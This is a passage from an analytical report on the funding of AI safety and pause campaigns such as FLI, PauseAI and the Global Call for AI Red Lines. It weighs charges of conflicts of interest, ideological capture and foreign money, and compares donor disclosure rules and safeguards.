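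His grants are further evidence of this. SFF's 2026 recommendations include $1.06 million of his money for PauseAI and its German branch. If he owned 0.1 per cent of Anthropic, a 1 per cent fall in its share price would cost him about $15 million, fourteen times as much as the grants. If he wanted to protect that stake, he would have little reason to fund campaigns against the company. PauseAI is also now accepting grants from someone whose wealth would fall if its campaign succeeded.

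FLI attacked Anthropic on 18 November, the day the company set its share price. In Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" and urged people to consider before the listing whether the returns were worth the danger to their families. He and Anthony Aguirre had also signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which CAIS organised. Tallinn was also on the CAIS board in 2024, so two organisations he has helped to govern condemned a company he had invested in, just as its shares were about to go on sale.

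The attack did Anthropic no visible financial harm. The company sold its shares above its advertised price range, and they rose 17 per cent on the first day. But FLI's directors could not have known beforehand that Tallinn's investment would be safe.

Given this evidence, the business charge is plausible only in a less direct form. Campaigners for a ban might frighten governments, which then reject the ban and settle for thresholds that the leading companies already meet. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. An investor in Anthropic could profit from a campaign for a ban if it led to such thresholds instead. The declarations that governments signed in the autumn of 2026 fit this theory, because they cover testing and reporting but contain no prohibitions. However, we would expect the same from cautious governments if nobody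 had campaigned for a ban.

The theory is only a possibility without evidence that a donor wanted the moderate result and funded the extreme demand to get it. FLI's conduct suggests otherwise, because it has also attacked Anthropic's moderate proposals. In the same November release, it accused the company of helping to weaken a California safety bill in 2024, and cited experts who thought a federal bill Anthropic had drafted would undercut the states and do too little to prevent a catastrophe.

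## The charge that campaign money serves an ideology or a foreign power

A donor who owns no shares in an AI company may still fund a campaign to spread a belief. Critics on the left say the money behind warnings about AI comes from people who care more about imagined future generations than about people AI harms today. On the right, senior American officials have contrasted the same donors' philosophy with "Americanism", and some members of Congress suspect that China is paying for opposition to data centres.

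The test for a business interest was whether a funder would profit even if the danger were imaginary, and people who give out of conviction would not. Critics who object to these funders' ideology say that their convictions are wrong, or that few people share them, and that money has spread those convictions further than argument would have.

### Longtermism and the harms of today

The left's main target is longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top moral priority. The philosopher Alice Crary, a critic of the movement, traces its concern with extinction partly to Nick Bostrom. She writes in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026) that he coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and argued a year later that colonising space could allow so many more people to live that reducing risks to that future should be our first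 concern.

Some invented numbers show why this worries people who study present harms. Suppose a $5 million grant would certainly save 1,000 people from disease, while the same sum spent on a campaign would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. For a donor who counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the campaign saves 80 lives on average, so the health grant is better. If the donor also counts 10¹⁶ people who might live later, the campaign saves 100 million lives on average, 100,000 times as many as the health grant. A grant that helped only living people would have to save more than 100 million of them to be the better choice.

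But a donor need not be a longtermist to prefer the campaign. If the campaign lowered the risk by more than one in eight million, it would do more good than the health grant, even counting only people alive today. The choice then depends on how likely the disaster is and how much a campaign can reduce that risk, and nobody can measure either.

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, objected in March 2023 when FLI cited it in the pause letter. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter promoted a set of priorities that "benefits the supporters of FLI". She added, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Other experts pointed out that several of the letter's backers were longtermists, according to Popular Science's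 *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*.

Mitchell's remark is hard to assess because "benefits" could mean two things. It could mean that FLI's backers saw their concerns get more attention, which is true but would be true of any successful campaign. It could also mean that they made money, for which there is much less evidence. Reuters called the Musk Foundation a major donor to FLI, but that description was badly out of date after Vitalik Buterin's gift.

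Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology. They argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and inspire the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says that the people in this race use the language of safety "to evade accountability". It also summarises the paper's claims that current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the movements, and that the race diverts resources and attention from more useful research.

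The sum can hardly refer to campaigns, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole 2026 round came to $63.6 million, and most of that went to other work. The list of rich sympathisers includes Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and Buterin, whose money has paid for campaigns to limit AI, but also Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who funds a political network that opposes AI regulation. Beliefs that people on both sides share cannot explain why one side wants a ban.

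The history of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Someone could accept everything Gebru and Torres say about eugenics and still think that a superintelligent machine might escape control. Their argument works better against donors who paid for AI development in the name of safety. Scribner (2026) notes in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

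Gebru and Torres object to machines meant to do everything, and ask researchers to build systems with a defined purpose instead. The ban on superintelligence that prohibition campaigns want would at least block the most ambitious of the machines they object to.

### Testing the distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument in steps. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, so a sceptic should check the reasoning for herself. In their version, the argument runs:

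1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. They think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear, and add that more investment could also pay for work on current problems. Many academics, politicians and charity workers with no company to protect have signed the same warnings as the executives.

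The explanation based on ChatGPT is plausible, though a lack of evidence for a cause does not rule out that cause. More importantly, none of the four effects concerns charitable grants, so a critic who thinks longtermist donors have left other work short of money could concede the whole first premise without weakening that criticism.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether frightening people about extinction makes them care less about present harms. In three online experiments, they showed 10,800 people headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about catastrophic ones. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about current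 harms.

This is good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed amount of worry, but it is weak evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Reading a few headlines doesn't use up anything scarce, but a parliamentary committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to superintelligence has no time left for software that wrongly stops people's benefits.

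Whether grants for distant dangers displace grants for present ones depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. Moskovitz, Cari Tuna and Buterin have also given to health causes, so if such donors lost interest in AI risk, malaria charities would probably gain more than researchers who study biased algorithms. The loss to health charities may be a good reason to criticise the donors, but it is a different complaint from the one AI ethics researchers make.

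Researchers who study present harms would gain grants and attention if donors accepted the distraction argument. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, just as Uuk's job doesn't make his reply wrong.

The argument also applies to some campaigns much better than to others. It applies most clearly to FLI's Statement on Superintelligence. Stop Killer Robots has no known longtermist donor, and it works on weapons, which people can fear without any theory of the far future. The Global Call's organisers chose not to centre their text on extinction.

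### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts on X that drew 173 million views, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Weeks of news coverage about the dangers of AI followed, and the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. The Trump administration, which wants faster development, chose effective altruism as its opponent.

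The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner reports that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations that are linked to effective altruism and want tougher rules. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The administration's memes also cast effective altruists as the enemy, according to Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*.

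A memo that circulated in the White House that month accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House wrote the memo. The mention of shrimp refers to effective altruists who worry about the suffering of farmed animals.

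Part of this charge has a factual basis. According to Forlini, a 2024 survey found that 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, about 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white, and their average age was 32. Campaigners who claim to speak for humanity should be uneasy if most of their money comes from such a narrow group. But the fear of AI has spread well beyond effective altruists. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Steve Bannon, who is not an effective altruist, also signed FLI's statement on superintelligence.

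The philosophical objection is that effective altruists give too little weight to their duties to the people close to them. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026) gives the example of a father who cares more about his daughter's smile than a stranger's. According to the essay, effective altruists see this preference as an evolutionary defect and believe that every sentient being has an equal moral claim.

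This is a real disagreement for most questions of charity, but it matters less for extinction, which would kill the daughter as well as the stranger. A nationalist and an effective altruist might still disagree about how much the United States should give up for a treaty. If it leads in AI, it would give up more than other countries, and someone who cares only about Americans might accept a somewhat larger risk to keep that lead. The dispute is then about how dangerous the technology is and whether China would keep its side of a bargain, and neither question depends on the moral value of shrimp.

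*The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), published by the Foundation for Freedom Online, makes a more elaborate version of the charge. It describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which safety groups produce alarming incidents, charities subsidise journalists who write about them, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give evaluators and regulators more power. Its evidence is mostly biographical. For example, it objects that an adviser to an OpenAI programme once proposed restrictions on Donald Trump's Facebook account, and that the head of the testing group METR has argued for open borders.

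The claim about journalists has some basis, since FLI helps fund the Tarbell Center's reporting fellowships. But the foundation would need to show that METR's results were different because of its chief executive's views on immigration. The theory is also about people who hope to inspect AI companies, so it doesn't fit PauseAI, which wants frontier training to stop.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed the Institute for Family Studies in the same year, which also fits poorly with the memo's description of people who despise families.

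Left-wing critics dislike effective altruism for nearly the opposite reasons. Sacks sees it as a threat to the industry, but *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. There are examples to support both views, because effective altruist donors have funded AI companies as well as their critics.

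### How effective altruists reply

Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, blames part of the hostility on misunderstanding and says the movement could explain itself better. He told AFP it "would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that for many years global health and development had received much more money than AI, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). When he took the job, well before the attacks, he had already written in *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA* that the movement was not longtermism either.

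Sjir Hoeijmakers, head of the charity platform Giving What We Can, told AFP it was a good thing that effective altruism has no leader, even if its story sometimes goes untold. The philosopher Peter Singer (2026) writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that donors who follow the charity evaluator GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. He also says that most people familiar with the movement's ideas support it. However, people who have chosen to learn about a movement are more likely than others to approve of it.

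These are fair answers to the claim that effective altruists care only about machines and shrimp, but they do not address whether the campaigns are independent of EA-linked donors. PauseAI would depend just as heavily on its two main EA-linked donors if those donors spent ten times as much on malaria.

### Allegations of foreign money

In September 2026 two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the Internal Revenue Service to investigate money with links to China. They allege that the Chinese Communist Party is using tax-exempt organisations and social media to turn Americans against AI data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). Their letters are about opposition to data centres, not campaigns for red lines or for a ban on superintelligence, so anyone who cites them against FLI or the Global Call is misusing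 them.

Even the fight over data centres has attracted competing stories about secret sponsors. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) blames the American left. In November, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots across ten states. Propaganda may have swayed some voters, but a sponsor would have had to be remarkably effective to account for that result.

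In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the US attorney general in a letter whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute, should have registered as a foreign agent. The institute studies AI policy and does not campaign for a ban. No official inquiry into foreign funding of the Global Call, FLI, ControlAI, PauseAI or Stop Killer Robots is publicly known.

When critics have no evidence of foreign funding, they sometimes allege sympathy for a foreign power instead. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, Erwin compares effective altruists to people who wanted the West to give up its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He infers their sympathy for China from their belief in helping all of humanity and does not allege that China pays them.

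An allegation of foreign control would need evidence that a government or its proxy both paid a campaign and directed what it did. The known payments from public bodies abroad, such as Austria's gift to Stop Killer Robots, are small or local, and none comes from China. The Chinese company Z.ai signed the Global Call, but signing is not evidence of funding. Because ControlAI and Stop Killer Robots have unnamed donors, outsiders cannot rule out that a foreign government or an AI company is among them.

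A campaign working for Beijing would presumably press for American restraint alone, since China would gain if only the United States stopped. The Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence ask for limits on everyone. ControlAI does report briefing lawmakers in four Western countries and none in China, so the West might bind itself first. That is a serious strategic worry, but it would arise even without Chinese funding, because Western legislators are the ones who will meet campaigners.

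### Who is attacking the safety movement

Tyler Johnston asked who was funding the people who questioned the campaigns' money. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts behind them, then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some posters called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or AI safety a project of the "woke left". Others argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long circulated, and each surged right after Coxon's resignation.

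Johnston concluded that much of the backlash came from accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and political groups working for the industry. He names the industry-affiliated groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Alliance for the Future, a dark-money group that need not reveal its donors. But he also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and by a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype.

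Johnston started from the message and looked for accounts that spread it, so he cannot say what share of all criticism of AI safety comes from the industry. A tie to the industry also does not show that someone was paid or told to post, and investors in AI have their own reasons to dislike regulation. A coordinated campaign would produce a surge like the one after 8 September, but so would a resignation viewed 173 million times. Johnston did not collect posts by supporters of regulation for comparison, and they were presumably posting a great deal that week too.

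Johnston's publisher, Model Republic, belongs to The Midas Project, the small watchdog that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The Midas Project is an advocacy group, and the finding helps its case. Readers need its donor list for the same reason they need the donor lists of the groups it investigates. Johnston does at least concede, though it does not help his side, that many well-funded groups are trying hard to spread warnings about AI.

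By the standard critics apply to Tallinn, Andreessen Horowitz has the clearer conflict of interest. The firm invests in AI companies, so it gains from light regulation whether or not AI is dangerous, while Tallinn stands to lose money if the campaigns he funds succeed. That is a reason to rely less on the firm's word about the risks, but it doesn't refute the firm's claim that rules can entrench large companies. People with no AI investments also make that claim.

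### Paid influencers

Model Republic has better evidence about a different kind of advocacy. Its *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles about AI, most without disclosing it. The investigator, Philip Dowdell, followed the shortened links in their posts. The links led first to a tracking address, which contained a code for the influencer and the campaign, and then to the article. Many of the final web addresses contained the name of Urban Legend, a right-wing marketing firm. Under terms included in an old version of its software, the firm pays influencers for clicks, sign-ups or donations.

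Dowdell found at least two dozen AI campaigns of this kind. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles, at most about one in eight, were cautious about AI or favoured safety measures.

The links are strong evidence that Urban Legend tracked the posts, and fairly strong evidence that it paid for them, but they rarely show who paid Urban Legend. One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, a dark-money group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz. In other cases Dowdell inferred the client from the article or its author. Urban Legend works for clients with conflicting aims, so the three cautious articles may have had a sponsor too. The company declined to comment.

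The one-in-eight figure also does not describe the whole market. Safety groups are unlikely to choose a right-wing marketing firm, and Dowdell's method would miss any that paid influencers through another agency or gave them grants. FLI's accounts, for example, do not show whether any of its marketing budget went to influencers. An undisclosed payment would deceive the audience equally whichever side made it.

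### Money in the 2026 elections

According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), political committees focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the American midterms by 6 November. Those that favour safety rules or want to curb the industry's power spent about $44.4 million, more than the $27.9 million or so spent by those that oppose strict regulation.

Leading the Future, the main network on the industry's side, received $25 million each from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. It lost all three of the competitive general-election races it entered and finished with more than $20 million unspent. Public First, the network that Anthropic supports, mostly won when it backed Democrats and lost when it backed Republicans. Two populist groups opposed a total of ten candidates. All ten lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. It is hard to separate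 the effect of the money from that of the swing to Democrats.

None of these networks campaigns for international limits. Their one link to the coalitions FLI has assembled is the American Federation of Teachers, which endorsed FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration and is among the funders of Guardrails Alliance, one of the two populist groups. The union was already spending its own money on AI politics, which counts against some critics' suspicion that FLI bought its endorsement.

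## Disclosure, refused donations and other safeguards

Accusations of secret funding are hard to settle because the law lets campaigns keep most donors' names private. Campaigns can disclose more than the law requires, refuse certain donations, or avoid depending heavily on any one funder.

### What the law makes public

An American charity must name its large donors to the tax authority on Schedule B of its annual return, Form 990, but it need not name them to anyone else. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), the public can see the size of each listed gift, unless that would clearly identify the donor, but cannot see donors' names. A reader may therefore learn that a campaign got $1 million from one source, but not who gave it.

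Names on an organisation's original application for tax exemption are public, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, so its first backers may be easier to find than its current ones. Private foundations, which are usually funded by one family or company, also have to reveal their donors. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) received 99 per cent of its revenue from a single donor in 2025, but it is not classed as a private foundation. Its accounts place it under a section of the tax code for charities that support other charities, so it does not have to reveal the donors named on its Schedule B.

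Advocacy groups that are not charities have even more privacy. Since 2020, most of them have had to keep a record of their donors but don't have to give the IRS the names unless it asks. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the safety side for using such a group to obscure its funding, while its main opponent, Leading the Future, names all its donors. But Leading the Future is an imperfect model, because it also funds its own dark-money group.

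European lobby registers come closer to identifying a campaign's backers. In the EU's Transparency Register, The Future Society, which co-manages the Global Call, declared a budget of €1.99 million for 2023 and named five contributors who supplied 96 per cent of it. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) reproduces the entry:

| Contributor | Euros |
|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | 750,000 |
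| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 377,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 365,000 |
| Laidir Foundation | 274,000 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | 155,000 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) table listed a $365,000 contribution from FLI that year but did not confirm that FLI paid it. The entry indicates that FLI did pay it, although the identical figure suggests that someone entered the dollar amount in a form meant for euros. FLI's known support for the Global Call's organisers before the launch therefore totals about $885,000.

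The two largest contributors provided more than half of The Future Society's income that year, but the original source of their money is less clear. The entry does not identify the owner of DALHAP Investments, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation distributes other people's money through donor-advised funds. Lightcone, FLI's sister organisation, had put $10 million into a fund there the year before, so some of the €377,000 may have come from the same source as FLI's own gift, or from any of the foundation's other donors.

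Germany's register lists every donor who gives a lobbying organisation more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its donations. FLI reports in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) that Lightcone gave it about €38.5 million in 2025, nearly all it received that year, and that the gift was unrestricted.

FLI also reported spending nothing on lobbying in Germany that year and employing no one to do it. However, it lists three people who lobby for it there, and it wants Germany to start negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. The three may have done little lobbying that year. FLI spent between €40,000 and €50,000 on lobbying there in 2024, according to an earlier Bundestag entry.

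France's lobbying register, the obvious place to look for CeSIA, does not show who funds an organisation. Organisations mainly report which decisions they tried to influence and roughly how much they spent doing so.

At the UN, an NGO that wants official consultative status has to explain its funding to a committee of governments. With this status it can send observers to certain meetings and submit written statements. The UN Economic and Social Council's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996) sets the rule:

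- The NGO's basic resources should come mainly from its members or national affiliates.
- If it receives voluntary contributions, it must reveal the donors and amounts to the committee.
- If it has other sources of finance, it must give the committee a satisfactory reason.
- It must openly declare any support from a government, direct or indirect.

This funding rule suits a membership organisation like Amnesty International better than it would suit FLI, which told the German register that it had received no membership fees. Disclosure under the rule is to governments, and the rule doesn't require anyone to publish a donor list. Member states decide whether to grant, suspend or withdraw the status, so a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons may have to show its donor list to states that are developing them.

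### Following a gift of $1 million

Suppose a woman who made her fortune in software wants to give $1 million to an American charity that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. She pays the money into a donor-advised fund and recommends a grant to the charity. The fund's sponsor, which the IRS says has legal control of the money once she pays it in, sends the charity the full sum.

Donor-advised funds are a very common way to give. They held $326 billion in 2023 and received almost $90 billion that year, according to *Donor-Advised Funds Regulation* (Leff, 2025).

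| Record | What a reader could find |
|---|---|
| The donor's own tax return | Nothing, because it is private |
| The sponsor's Form 990 | A $1 million grant to the campaign, among all the sponsor's other grants |
| The campaign's Form 990 | A $1 million contribution from an unnamed source |
| A European lobby register, if the campaign has an entry and the gift is large enough | The sponsor's name and the amount |
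| The campaign's website | Whatever the campaign and the donor agree to publish |

The sponsor may not even have to report her to the IRS. A charity with broad public support lists only donors whose gifts exceed 2 per cent of the year's contributions, so it would list hers only if:

0.02 × total contributions < $1 million

That is true only if the sponsor took in less than $50 million that year, and the big sponsors take in far more.

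A patient reader could match the $1 million from an unnamed source in the campaign's return with the grant in the sponsor's return. This would show which sponsor paid, but not which of its donors had recommended the grant. Even a leaked copy of the campaign's Schedule B would list only the sponsor, because the sponsor legally made the gift.

What gets disclosed depends heavily on the route she chooses. If she gave through a private foundation she set up, anyone could look up both her contribution to the foundation and its grant to the campaign. If she gave directly, the campaign would know who she was, but the public still would not. If she used the fund but chose a campaign in Paris, the sponsor's return would show a grant to Europe but not the recipient's name.

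Records also appear late, so a gift can pay for an entire campaign, from launch to UN vote, before anything about it becomes public. The latest FLI return that ProPublica lists is for 2024.

### Publishing accounts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made its finances page more informative during 2026. In June, the page still gave FLI's 2024 spending in rounded, unaudited percentages. FLI has since replaced these with dollar amounts for 2025 from its audited accounts and added a link to its latest tax return.

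Neither version of the page names Lightcone. In the older version, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said that it received $85,000 from individual and new donors in 2024 and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment. Its accounts for that year, however, show contributions of $21.1 million. The two statements are consistent because FLI regards its sister organisation's savings as its own endowment, but readers can learn this only from a note in the 2025 accounts or an entry in the German register.

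Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and does not lobby, follows a stricter model. It lists the donor, month and amount of every gift of $70,000 or more, except for the amount of one grant from Schmidt Sciences for a set of open mathematical problems. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists the nonprofit's paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not the sums, and discloses that the nonprofit invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares.

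Anyone can use the list to check how dependent Epoch AI is on one funder. The gifts with stated amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million, or 96 per cent. The largest single grant, $22.7 million, arrived in October 2026. The figures show that Epoch AI has no large secret donor, but they are also its critics' best evidence that it could not easily survive without Coefficient Giving.

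Epoch AI's list also shows that people who give through donor-advised funds can be named. Three of the listed gifts came through such funds, including $600,000 from Jaan Tallinn, and Epoch AI names the donor of each. A campaign could ask any donor it knows for permission to name them, and decline large gifts from those who refuse.

If FLI adopted this format, the entries for recent years would be short, since almost all of its funding came from Lightcone. The entries for the early years would be more informative, because they would show whether Elon Musk contributed anything after 2015. Publishing them may not do much to raise trust in FLI, since experiments on whether disclosure raises trust have had mixed results.

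### Refusing money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) accepts no donations from Big Tech, AI companies or governments. In June 2026, the rule on its website covered only Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. The rule now also covers "any other AI company" and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. The ban on government donations may only formalize existing practice, since FLI told the Bundestag register for both 2024 and 2025 that it had received no public grants above €10,000.

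This rule lets FLI answer critics who think an AI company is paying it to attack a competitor. But the rule does not mention a company's founders, employees or investors. It also does not cover the holdings of FLI's sister organisations, such as Lightcone's stakes in unnamed private companies.

FLI could extend the rule to people who hold large stakes in AI companies, but it would then need to know who its donors are. A sponsor can forward a gift from an Anthropic employee without naming the employee. The IRS form provides for such gifts, though a charity may list a contributor as anonymous only if it does not know who the contributor is. A refusal rule that allows anonymous gifts depends on the donor's honesty.

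FLI can also easily refuse money that it does not need. Lightcone has covered FLI's budget, and a cheque from a technology company would hardly have changed what FLI could do. PauseAI was months from closing in the summer of 2026. If it had refused a large corporate gift then, that would have been much stronger evidence of its principles than FLI's policy is of FLI's.

By contrast, Epoch AI works for the companies it studies. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes. This arrangement may be adequate for a research group whose calculations others can check, but it would be a poor one for a campaign that asks governments to stop those companies, because readers could not be sure which demands the campaign had decided not to make.

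### Directors with interests of their own

A refusal rule deals with money from outside. For the interests of its own directors and staff, FLI has a written procedure, the Future of Life Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024). It works like this:

1. A director who notices a possible conflict tells the board the relevant facts.
2. The director gives a view on whether it is a real conflict, then leaves the meeting while the others decide.
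3. If they find a conflict, the director may provide information about the proposed transaction but has to leave again before the final discussion and vote.
4. The others approve the transaction only after considering whether it benefits FLI, whether it is fair, and whether FLI could reasonably get a better deal.

FLI designed the procedure mainly for salaries, contracts and deals with a director's own company. It has no clause about directors who donate to FLI or whose investments would lose value if a campaign succeeded. A vote to publish an attack on Anthropic is not a transaction, so it makes little sense to ask whether FLI could have got a better deal.

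The definitions are broader than the procedure. They count any financial interest that might influence a director's judgement as a potential conflict, and even the appearance of one. They exclude remote interests, such as a mutual fund that holds a little of a company's stock, but Tallinn's direct investment in Anthropic is not remote. On a plain reading, he should have declared it before the board discussed the company. FLI has to keep minutes of such declarations but does not have to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether he declared the investment or left the room.

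FLI has changed how it describes Jaan Tallinn's role. In June 2026 its website said that donors do not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn", and that the board and internal teams decide those positions. It now says that he takes part in decisions as one of five directors, under the same policy as everyone else. Staff develop the positions, and the board makes sure that they fit the mission. Tallinn may have less say than he used to, or FLI may only have changed the wording, which makes the same influence sound smaller.

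The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, has a stricter rule for strong conflicts of interest. It asks the people concerned to withdraw from the decision and to keep their opinions to themselves if these could bias it. GovAI clearly needs this rule because its founder, Allan Dafoe, chairs its advisory board and works at Google DeepMind. FLI would do well to copy it, since a well-informed investor who briefs four colleagues on Anthropic and then withdraws may affect the result more than his single vote would.

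Recusal also works poorly on a small board whose members are close. Two of FLI's five directors received pay or fees from it in 2025, and two, Max Tegmark and Meia Chita-Tegmark, are married to each other. When the board sets a director's pay, only two or three members might have no personal interest.

The policy is less strict about FLI's sister organisations. A director's post at a partner organisation does not in itself count as a conflict. Anthony Aguirre sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Lightcone, so when Lightcone makes its yearly grant to FLI, he is a director of both the giver and the recipient. This probably does no harm while the two organisations have the same goals, but it means that nobody independent is asking whether FLI spends the money well.

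### Unrelated donors, joint campaigns and rival signatories

A campaign can protect itself against losing its main donor, a risk none of these rules addresses, by finding several unconnected donors. The Future Society has done this better than most. By the formula for donor concentration, it had the equivalent of 4.2 equal donors in 2023, compared with 1.0 for FLI in 2025. Its largest contributor supplied 38 per cent of its 2023 income. Losing that contributor would have forced painful cuts, but the others could have kept the organisation open.

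The calculation assumes that the five contributors were separate. If all the money from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation had come from Lightcone's fund there, FLI and its sister organisation would together have supplied 37 per cent, and the effective number of donors would fall to 3.3. A campaign that wants credit for having many donors needs to show that they are separate.

Running a campaign jointly can also help protect it from pressure by funders. If one of CeSIA's funders disliked the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* and withdrew its money, The Future Society could continue without CeSIA's help. A funder who wanted to change the text would have to persuade both organisations. However, organisers may share funders. SFF has recommended grants to all three bodies that launched the call, and FLI has supported two of them. Mark Nitzberg, whom the call lists as an organiser, directs the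 Berkeley centre and is interim head of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, to which FLI gave $1.5 million in 2024.

Joint campaigns are also less transparent, because they usually have no accounts of their own. CeSIA and The Future Society could solve this for the Global Call by publishing a one-page budget.

Campaigns can also collect signatures from people who would not knowingly help each other. The Global Call did this unusually well. Its signatories include OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's head of information security, as well as the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang. In Britain, ControlAI has similarly drawn supporters from opposing parties, including the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds and the Conservative Sir John Whittingdale.

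It is unlikely that all these people would lend their names to a scheme to enrich one company or strengthen one country. Their agreement is weaker evidence about particular rules, because the Global Call's organisers do not ask anyone to endorse a specific red line, and rivals can easily agree that AI needs limits while each expects the limits to fall on someone else. Signatories also have no control over what the organisers do afterwards, so the list of names at the launch does not show whether a funder influenced the campaign's later proposals.

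### What four campaigns disclose

The table compares what the Global Call, ControlAI, PauseAI's global organisation and FLI tell readers about their donors.

| | Global Call | ControlAI | PauseAI | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the web pages | July 2026 | August 2026 | Undated | Second half of 2026 |
| Who receives the money | CeSIA and The Future Society | ControlAI | A Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI | An American charity |
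| Funders it names | None | None on its home page | Donors, on a separate funding page | Musk, Buterin, Tallinn and Erik Otto, a "featured donor"; Lightcone only in its accounts |
| Size of each gift | Not given | Not given on its home page | On the funding page | Given only for Lightcone, in its accounts |
| Other public records | The Future Society's EU entry; CeSIA's appeals | No grant in SFF's table | SFF's grant table | German register; Form 990 |

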